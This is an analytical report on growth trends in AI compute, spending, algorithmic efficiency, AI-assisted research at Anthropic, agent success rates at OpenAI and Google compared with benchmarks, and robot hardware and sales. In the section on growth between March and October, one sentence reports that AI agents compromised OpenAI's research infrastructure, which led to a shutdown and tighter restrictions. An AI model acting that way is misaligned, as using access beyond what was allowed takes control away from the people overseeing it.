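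Power needs doubled about every year, so computing per watt doubled only about every three years. Koomey's doubling time for computers in general since 2000 was 2.6 years.

Some developers' budgets have grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

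Training compute has been doubling about 2.3 times a year. Even at its historical pace of one doubling in transistor counts every two years, Moore's law would account for only about a fifth of that growth.

### Chip sales and the capacity to run agents

Sales figures show the growth of the whole industry, including the chips that run finished models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin processors.

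These figures measure sales, and the total stock of chips can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock's computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. The stock would keep growing for a while even if sales levelled off. If sales had grown 2.5-fold a year for a long period and then stayed constant, and no chips wore out, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

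Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An agent produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chips have to read a large part of the model from memory. The speed of the memory and of the links between chips therefore often matters more than the speed of arithmetic. Newer chips have much faster memory and links. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

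Growth in AI computing power usually comes more from shipping more chips than from improving them, even in a quarter when a manufacturer introduces a more powerful chip. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. It shipped about 65 percent more chips, and the average chip was about 21 percent more powerful.

### Algorithmic efficiency

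Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less compute to reach a given result. In 2024 Anson Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI analyzed more than 200 test results of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

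Gains in algorithmic efficiency may depend on spending. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that some of the most important advances, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, these gains would slow once developers stopped building larger models.

The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level. This is a poor measure of algorithmic efficiency because it also reflects cheaper chips, price competition and the use of large models to train small ones.

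| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.3-fold | 29 months |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2024 | 1.4-fold | 24 months |
| Cost of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2024–2026 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
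| Computing power of all AI chips | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2023–2026 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Capacity to run agents | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5 months |
| Training compute | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |

Researchers often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", the amount older methods would have needed to get the same result. On these central estimates, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, or 3.8 doublings. Moore's law would account for about an eighth of those doublings.

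### Money, power, chips and data

Growth that depends so heavily on spending can't last as long as Moore's law has. Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If that quadrupled every year for four more years, it would reach about $10 trillion, a third of the current output of the US economy.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, continued growth is feasible until about 2030. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Joel Becker of METR also described forecasts in which physical limits remain manageable until then, but he thought money might be the tighter constraint. His baseline forecast assumes that the rate at which time horizons double is proportional to the rate at which compute doubles. If compute doubled half as often, a time horizon that had been doubling every four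 months would then double every eight.

Revenue has paid for part of the expansion. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Later that year, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, that revenue had levelled off far below what could justify current spending.

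The largest buyers of chips have also been using up their cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding.

In the same Overcoming Bias post, Hanson mentions fears of a market crash and of big cuts in spending on AI development. A fall in share prices would make the next round of construction more expensive, but it would not stop what companies had already paid for.

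Electricity is a more immediate limit for the AI industry as a whole than for a single training site. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre needs about 1.1 gigawatts. If the largest site's power doubled every year from that level, it would reach about 18 gigawatts in four years, between 3 and 4 percent of average US consumption. All AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. If the total is 30 gigawatts, four yearly doublings would take it to 480, roughly what the United States uses now.

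Chip supply can't grow quickly because a new factory takes years to build, and AI chips also need advanced memory that only a few companies make. Text for training models is limited too. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and other researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can postpone this shortage in mathematics and programming, where models can train on their own attempts because software can check them, but many other kinds of work have no automatic check.

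### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI could offset some of these limits by speeding up the research that makes each dollar of compute more useful. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026 by interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

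METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company had tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals had.

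METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If that is right, the central estimate implies that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called this attribution very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. If that is right, other improvements must have accelerated greatly. If the index rises by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic began with the industry's 2.3 doublings a year from compute and 1.5 from algorithms, then total progress 1.9 times as fast requires 7.3 doublings a year. With compute still supplying 2.3, algorithms and better data would have to supply about 5, more than three times as many as before.

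Anthropic employees reported even larger effects in informal polls, where they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be right. If AI made 55 percent of a research project 12 times as fast but didn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run, the whole project would go about twice as fast.

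Researchers' use of AI is also a poor guide to progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend must soon slow.

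In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. METR's judgement is still worth more than an outsider's guess because of the access it had.

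### Explanations that rely on spending

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute the speed-up to growth in spending and other inputs. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee, reports that sceptics of METR's study similarly object that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

This objection weakens the claim that AI drives most of Anthropic's progress more than it weakens the claim that progress sped up. Spending that grows fourfold every year can produce steady gains in the index, but the gains won't speed up unless something changes. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such a change, because a company also spends money on experiments, data and staff, and a faster rise in any of these could have contributed.

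Most of the evidence that would settle the question is secret. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the redacted material included how much of the progress came from compute, data and algorithms. The article also mentions increased hiring as a possible cause.

Hanson adds that the speed-up could be a single jump, an effect of saturated or gamed benchmarks, or the result of moving training compute towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The last explanation has a precedent. Epoch AI notes that the ECI's speed-up around April 2024 roughly coincided with the turn to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI agents were then much too weak to have doubled the pace of research, so a new training method can produce an acceleration of this size without AI doing much of the research.

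### How much AI can do without people

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported testing six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores.

That result is consistent with METR's assessment. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted people and could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training by itself. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can speed up a team even if people still supply the best ideas.

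Such feedback doesn't have to produce ever faster growth. Engineers have used computers to design chips for half a century, but transistor counts kept doubling about every two years rather than faster, because each doubling took more research than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates whether AI's feedback loops are strong enough to outweigh this kind of increasing difficulty. For each link in a loop, it estimates the percentage gain that follows from a 1 percent gain in the previous link, then multiplies these figures. A rough calculation with existing data suggests that the loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger. The paper also allows that AI may get better at research benchmarks without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy.

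## AI capability in real work compared with benchmark trends

Researchers choose benchmark tasks in advance and usually pick ones that a program can score, whereas people at work give an AI whatever they need done that day. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how often AI agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own staff. These data allow a first check of whether the exponential growth on METR's chart also appears in practice. Capability and effect have diverged before with weapons. As they became deadlier, armies spread out and daily casualty rates fell.

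### How OpenAI and Google counted successes

OpenAI published its first figures in September, covering January to July. It grouped its researchers' requests to coding agents by the estimated time a person would have needed, and used an AI classifier to judge whether each one had succeeded. It left out requests with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A task could count as successful even if a person had helped, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

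The November update counted only the tasks that agents finished alone. OpenAI found that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

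These rates are much lower than METR's results suggest. On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a 50% time horizon of about a working week, while OpenAI's agents failed at nearly two-thirds of tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which includes the chart, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

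### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used both companies' data to estimate 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. He then estimated horizons on METR's scale from the models' ECI scores, using his rule that each five-point increase doubles the 80% horizon. This gave roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the estimates from the companies' data.

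The benchmark side of this comparison is partly extrapolated. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using four hours instead of nine would make the gap at OpenAI 15-fold, but it would also compare an older model with newer ones.

Progress on the benchmark beat expectations, and Naam does not complain that it was slow. In January, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By November, METR's figure was already around 40. Agents still did far worse on everyday requests than on the benchmark.

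### Why the same agents do worse at work

Part of the gap comes from whose working time the researchers count. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used the times of people new to the project, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gaps by ten would leave 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. But this correction is right only if the companies' estimates assume such an expert, and OpenAI's September post defines task length as the time a human would take, without specifying an expert.

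Ambiguous requests can have an even larger effect. METR writes its instructions so that a capable person could complete the task from them, but a busy researcher may leave out something essential. Suppose 15 percent of requests can't be completed because they are too vague or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80 percent of all requests, an agent must succeed on 94 percent of the rest, which raises the required odds of success from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, that shortens the horizon by a factor of 10.7. If only 10 percent of requests are faulty, the factor is 3.3.

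Naam's adjustment for OpenAI accounts for problems of this kind, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions. But that uncertainty makes the 16-minute estimate imprecise, because a small change in the assumed share of bad requests changes it several-fold.

The standard of success differs too. METR had warned about this before Naam wrote. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. If the same were true at every task length, the agents would have no 80% horizon by the maintainers' standard, because they could never succeed more than about half the time.

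These differences don't make the workplace data wrong. A company deciding how much work to hand over to AI needs a figure that accounts for vague requests and picky reviewers. But the gap between workplace and benchmark results reflects differences between the two settings as well as any exaggeration in the benchmark.

### Growth between March and October

A constant gap between performance at work and on the benchmark would leave the growth rate unchanged. If the tasks agents could complete at work were always a thirty-third as long as those they could complete on the benchmark, performance at work would be about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

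Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, on the grounds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Under Naam's rule, that corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon every 3.7 months. Benchmark trends therefore predicted only about one doubling in those four months, and showing that it didn't happen requires accurate measurements of the horizon in both June and October.

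The March and October success rates allow a rough check over a longer period. The table is based on a success curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two rates for each month. The two groups of tasks are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| Measure | March | October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon at work | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
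| 80% horizon at work | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |
| 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's internal ECI | – | – | 3.8-fold | 3.7 months |

The length of work tasks that agents could complete with 50 percent success grew not much more slowly than the benchmark rate. At 80 percent success, it grew about a fifth as fast. Both results come from the same four success rates. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length. A flatter curve reaches 80 percent at a shorter task length, so growth at that level was slower.

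The 80% horizons also lie far outside the range of these data. The 80% horizon for October would be 24 minutes if agents had succeeded on 33 percent of the longer tasks instead of 35, and under 10 minutes if they had succeeded on 37 percent. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in either case. Slow growth at 80 percent could be real, perhaps because vague requests and broken tools cause a steady share of failures that better models can't prevent. Confirming that growth is slow would require good data on short tasks.

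Changes in what people delegate could distort both growth rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself gave this warning about the comparison and had updated its method for it. Suppose a fifth of requests are for monitoring training runs, with 79 percent success, and the rest are for code to run finished models, with 25 percent. The overall success rate is 36 percent. If monitoring grows to half of all requests, the overall success rate rises to 52 percent even though the agents have not improved.

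OpenAI's September post reports that research and infrastructure code dominated the agents' work in January, and that monitoring and technical help then grew notably. If monitoring and technical help also became more common among the longer tasks, the published rates overstate the agents' progress.

People also hand over harder work as they come to trust an AI, which has the opposite effect. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In about the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a researcher may also start delegating the trickier four-hour jobs.

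During Naam's period, on 20 July, OpenAI shut down the system that ran its training environments after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the system with tighter restrictions. With less access, agents may then have failed at jobs they could have done in June.

### From finished tasks to finished products

Even a correct success rate is weak evidence of how much more an organisation produces. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

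Two simple explanations fit this single before-and-after comparison equally well but imply different futures. Under Amdahl's law, only the coding gets faster, so a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding that yields 1.3 times as many releases means that coding was about 36 percent of the work. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. Alternatively, every doubling of coding activity might add about 19 percent to releases, no matter how much coding has already increased. Exponential growth in coding would then produce exponential growth in releases, at about a quarter of the rate.

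Estimates for AI companies also need to distinguish activity from output. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merge each day plausibly means coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. This implies that six people with agents produce about as much as ten without, or about two-thirds more per person. The question was hypothetical, and staff may be less willing to give up colleagues in a real choice. OpenAI has also seen fewer researchers come to the office hours that several teams hold to help with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

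The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also tried to measure improvements directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1 percent improvement cost an estimated $2,500 in labour. METR gave each AI model up to $10,000 to improve on a highly tuned version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked, while the newer GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent.

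That is progress, but a rise from zero has no doubling time. METR also tested the models alone, although researchers normally work alongside them, and didn't test the successors to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Discoveries are closer still to what people want from research. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. This avoids both artificial tasks and estimates of human time, but a count of discoveries depends on how hard people are looking and treats minor and major results alike.

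Counts can also change after publication. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A series that ended in August would miss that release, so conclusions drawn from it about the pace of discovery could quickly go out of date.

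### Levels and growth rates

Let *B* be the time horizon on a benchmark and *R* the horizon at work. A simple way to relate them is

R = c × B^γ,

where *c* sets the size of the gap and γ (gamma) determines how much growth carries over. If γ is 1, the two horizons double equally often, however large the gap. If γ is 0.5, the horizon at work doubles half as often.

Google's chart has data from only one date, which can show how far *R* is below *B* but not γ, so it can't be used to judge whether progress at work is exponential. OpenAI's figures for March and October give a γ of about 0.7 at the 50 percent threshold and 0.2 at 80 percent. If the benchmark trend continued, either value would still mean exponential growth at work, with a doubling time of 5 or 19 months, but the gap would widen because this growth is slower than on the benchmark. Two dates aren't enough to establish that growth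 is exponential, though, because a straight line would fit them equally well.

According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The share doubled more than four and a half times in six months, but it can't keep up that pace because two more doublings would take it past 100 percent. The estimate is also based partly on Claude's own ratings.

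Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. Researchers need such a scale to call growth in capability exponential. The objection still applies when capability is measured by the human working time that office tasks take, but this measure has a practical meaning because an employer can compare the hours an agent saves with the cost of running and checking it.

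A company could learn much more about the growth of AI ability by keeping a fixed sample of old requests, giving them to each new model and having the same people grade the results. It would then be less likely to mistake changes in what people delegate for changes in what models can do. The sample would have to include tasks that current agents almost always fail, or it would become too easy within a year or two, as METR's first task suites did.

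## Robot hardware, prices and numbers

A robot's computer and software can improve as fast as those in other machines, but the robot also needs motors, joints, sensors and usually a battery. Most of these parts improve by a few percent a year. Sales of some kinds of robot have grown much faster, because they depend on demand and factory capacity as well as performance.

### Prices of industrial robots

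Factory robots have the longest price record. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that the average robot price in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or by about 80 percent after adjustment for better performance. The adjusted price therefore halved about every six and a half years.

That pace did not last. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which surveyed the industry at the time, reported in *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005) that unadjusted prices stopped falling after 2000 and that adjusted prices were falling more slowly than before. UNECE attributed this to robots spreading beyond car factories to buyers who needed them tailored to particular jobs.

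For later years, the average price has to be calculated by dividing the value of sales by the number of robots sold. The main source is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009) reports that manufacturers sold 113,345 industrial robots for about $6.2 billion in 2008, or $54,700 each. Tobe's *2011 Industrial & Service Robotics Statistics* (2012) gives figures for 2011 that work out to $51,200 each. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of installations at a record $16.7 billion but doesn't name the year. If it was 2024, when factories installed 542,000 robots according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), the average was about $30,800.

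On these figures, the price halves every 19 years, or every 12 years after adjusting for US inflation. Part of the fall comes from a change in which robots factories buy, because China's share of installations rose from 7 percent in 2008 to more than half in 2024, and Chinese manufacturers sell cheaper robot arms.

The arm is also only part of what buyers pay for. IFR estimated that complete robot systems, including software, accessories and engineering, were worth $19 billion in 2008, three times as much as the robots alone, so about two-thirds of the spending went to things other than the robots.

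### Arms, motors, batteries and lidar

Two robot arms show how slowly the mechanics have improved. The American PUMA 560 of the late 1970s weighed about 54 kilograms, had a reach of about 0.9 metres and could carry about 2.5 kilograms. It could return to the same point to within 0.1 millimetres (its repeatability). The German KUKA KR 6 R900 of 2012 had nearly the same weight and reach, but could carry 6 kilograms with a repeatability of 0.03 millimetres.

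The table compares these gains with those of other components. Lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

| Measure | Period | Change | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload of a 50-kilogram arm | Late 1970s–2012 | 2.5 to 6 kg | 27 years |
| Repeatability of the same arms | Late 1970s–2012 | 0.1 to 0.03 mm | 20 years |
| Energy per kilogram, best commercial lithium-ion cells | 1991–2024 | 80 to about 300 watt-hours | 17 years |
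| Peak power per kilogram, Toyota Prius motor | 2004–2010 | 1.1 to 1.6 kilowatts | 11 years |
| Industrial robot price, adjusted for quality | 1990–2005 | Down about 80% | 6.5 years |
| Price of battery packs per kilowatt-hour | 2013–2024 | About $800 to $115 | 4 years |
| Price of a lidar unit | 2007–2025 | $75,000 to under $200 | 2 years |

Lidar is the only robot hardware whose price has fallen as fast as that of chips. Its manufacturers moved many of the lasers and detectors onto chips and found a mass market in cars, so lidar is another case of robotics benefiting from exponential trends in other industries. The price comparison overstates the improvement, though, because the 2007 unit spun to see in all directions, while the cheap newer one sees only forward.

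How fast batteries are improving depends on the measure. Their price has halved every four years, but the energy they store per kilogram takes about four times as long to double. Price matters more to someone buying a thousand robots, but the slower trend is more important for robots that walk, because they have to carry the battery's weight.

Motor improvements help robots less than the table suggests. Power is torque (turning force) multiplied by speed, and Toyota raised the motor's power mainly by making it spin faster. The top speed rose from 6,000 to 13,500 revolutions per minute between the two models, while the maximum torque fell from 400 to 207 newton-metres. A robot's elbow turns slowly and needs high torque. A faster motor can supply that torque only through more gearing, which adds weight and friction.

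### Why robot bodies gain little from shrinking

Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors were faster and used less power. This worked because a bit has no weight and a computer can represent it with ever less charge, but a robot has to move objects that stay the same size.

A motor's magnetic field pushes on the surface of its rotor, the part that turns. The push per unit area depends on the magnets, the iron and the current, none of which improves when the motor gets smaller. Torque is this push multiplied by the rotor's surface area and its radius. If every dimension of a robot arm and its motors halves, the rotor's area falls to a quarter and its radius to a half, so the torque falls to an eighth. The arm is also half as long, which doubles the force a given torque produces at the hand. The smaller arm can therefore lift about a quarter as much.

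A robot built at half scale has a quarter of the strength but only an eighth of the weight, so it is twice as strong for its weight. This is why small robots can be so agile, but it doesn't help them lift a 20-kilogram box.

Engineers can instead run more current through the same motor, but heat soon limits this. Torque is proportional to the current, while heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. The motor produces heat even when it holds a box still and does no mechanical work.

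Stored energy depends on the amount of material in the battery, so halving a battery's length, width and height cuts the energy it stores to an eighth. A walking robot that uses 500 watts on average would run for four hours on a 10-kilogram battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram. An eight-hour shift needs a second 10-kilogram battery, and carrying the extra weight uses more power. If energy per kilogram doubles every 17 years, a single 10-kilogram battery will last the full shift in 17 years. Over the same period, a two-year doubling would make chips about 360 times better.

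Developers can partly avoid this limit. The Chinese company UBTECH has built a humanoid robot that changes its own batteries. More efficient joints would also help, but neither approach offers repeated doublings.

### Humanoid prices and shipments

Humanoids have become cheaper much faster than other robots. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sold its H1 for about $90,000 in 2023, its G1 for $16,000 in 2024 and its R1 for $5,900 in 2025. Those prices halved every six months, but the robots also got smaller. The H1 is about 1.8 metres tall, the G1 1.3 metres and the R1 1.2 metres, and the smaller machines can lift much less. Full-size humanoids have also become cheaper. The company 1X began taking orders for a 1.68-metre household robot at $20,000 in late 2025. Two or three years of list prices for different machines are not enough to establish a trend.

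Nobody agrees on how many humanoids manufacturers sold in 2025:

- IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts about 7,000, all taller than 1.4 metres and intended for commercial or professional use.
- The research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026).
- IDC, another research firm, put the figure at about 18,000, six times as many as in 2024, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*.

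Humanoid robot shipments grew very fast in 2026 on any consistent count. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports 19,100 in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 a year earlier, a doubling about every six months. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 for the same period, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) puts Counterpoint's total for the year at over 38,000 by the end of September.

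Mixing these counts produces very different growth rates. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) gives both IFR's count of 7,000 for 2025 and Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for 2026, which suggest 13-fold growth. IDC's 18,000 and Counterpoint's forecast of a little over 50,000 suggest less than threefold growth. Forecasters also expect growth to slow. The projections TechNode cites, 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, imply a doubling every 16 months.

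Few of these robots do factory work. IFR's secretary general told The Straits Times that many of the 2025 machines had gone to research institutions or to companies collecting training data, and that carmakers were testing at most a few dozen in their plants. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 to robots that greet and guide people. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, expected to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Factory and warehouse uses were still trials. These sales show that buyers want to try humanoids, but they don't show that the robots pay for themselves.

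### Growth in other kinds of robot

IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, compared with UNECE's minimum estimate of 848,000 for 2004. The table also includes service robots, IFR's term for robots outside manufacturing, and divides them into professional robots, such as those in hospitals and warehouses, and personal robots, which are mostly vacuum cleaners and toys. The personal figure for 2018 comes from IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019).

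| Robots | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, in use | 2004–2025 | 848,000 to 5 million | 8 years |
| Industrial, installed per year | 2008–2025 | 113,000 to 600,000 | 7 years |
| Industrial, installed per year in China | 2008–2025 | 7,900 to 354,000 | 3 years |
| Industrial, installed per year elsewhere | 2008–2025 | 105,000 to about 250,000 | 14 years |
| Professional service, sold per year | 2011–2025 | 16,400 to 250,000 | 4 years |
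| Personal, sold per year | 2011–2018 | 2.5 million to 16.3 million | 2.6 years |
| Personal, sold per year | 2018–2025 | 16.3 million to 34.2 million | 6.6 years |

The rows for service robots are rough, because a different sample of suppliers answers IFR's survey each year. For this reason, IFR strongly discourages comparing its service robot reports.

The number of industrial robots has grown about as fast as investment in a growing economy, and China accounts for most of the increase. Growth has also been uneven. Sales were flat from 2005 to 2008, and IFR expected them to fall by about 40 percent in 2009 because of the financial crisis. It forecast a slow recovery to 103,800 robots in 2012, but sales had already reached 166,000 in 2011. IFR forecasts growth through 2029 at a rate that would double installations in a little over nine years.

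### The forecasts in *Wired for War*

Singer collected several forecasts about robots in homes and factories, mostly from industry analysts, companies and governments.

| Forecast or plan | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 55.5 million personal robots in the world | 2010 | About 11 million sold by then |
| A robot in every South Korean home | 2013 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Personal robots in the homes of 10 percent of Americans | 2014 | Probably about 5 percent |
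| A robotics industry that rivals cars and computers | 2025 | Far smaller than either |

Manufacturers had sold about 7.2 million personal robots by the end of 2008, according to IFR, and sold nearly 4 million more in the next two years. The forecast of 55.5 million for 2010 was five times too high, even when robots that had since broken are counted. In September 2010, IFR expected sales of only about 11 million from 2010 to 2013, according to Vision Systems Design's *Market for service robots strengthens, especially for professional use*. Total sales seem to have passed 55.5 million in about 2018, eight years later than forecast.

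The South Korean figure came from a plan announced by the Ministry of Information and Communication, a ministry the government abolished in 2008. The country had about 18 million households in 2013. Manufacturers had sold only about 13 million personal robots worldwide by the end of 2011, so the plan would have required a very large share of all the personal robots they made.

The American forecast came closer. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and dominated the US market, had sold about 12 million home robots worldwide by the end of 2014. If half of them were in separate American homes, about 5 percent of US households had one. Worldwide sales then grew rapidly, so the forecast probably came true a few years late.

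The forecast for 2025 combined dollars and jobs. Tripling the $16.7 billion value of industrial robots to allow for complete systems gives about $50 billion. Service robots add tens of billions at most, so the total is still well below the sales of Toyota alone, which were more than $300 billion in the year to March 2025.

Singer also wrote that factory robotics was growing by 39 percent a year in the United States. At that rate, installations would have grown about 270-fold between 2008 and 2025, but in North America as a whole they grew about threefold. Singer thought iRobot might become the Ford or General Electric of the twenty-first century, but it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Consumer robot sales worldwide rose by 37 percent that year, with much of the increase going to iRobot's Chinese competitors.

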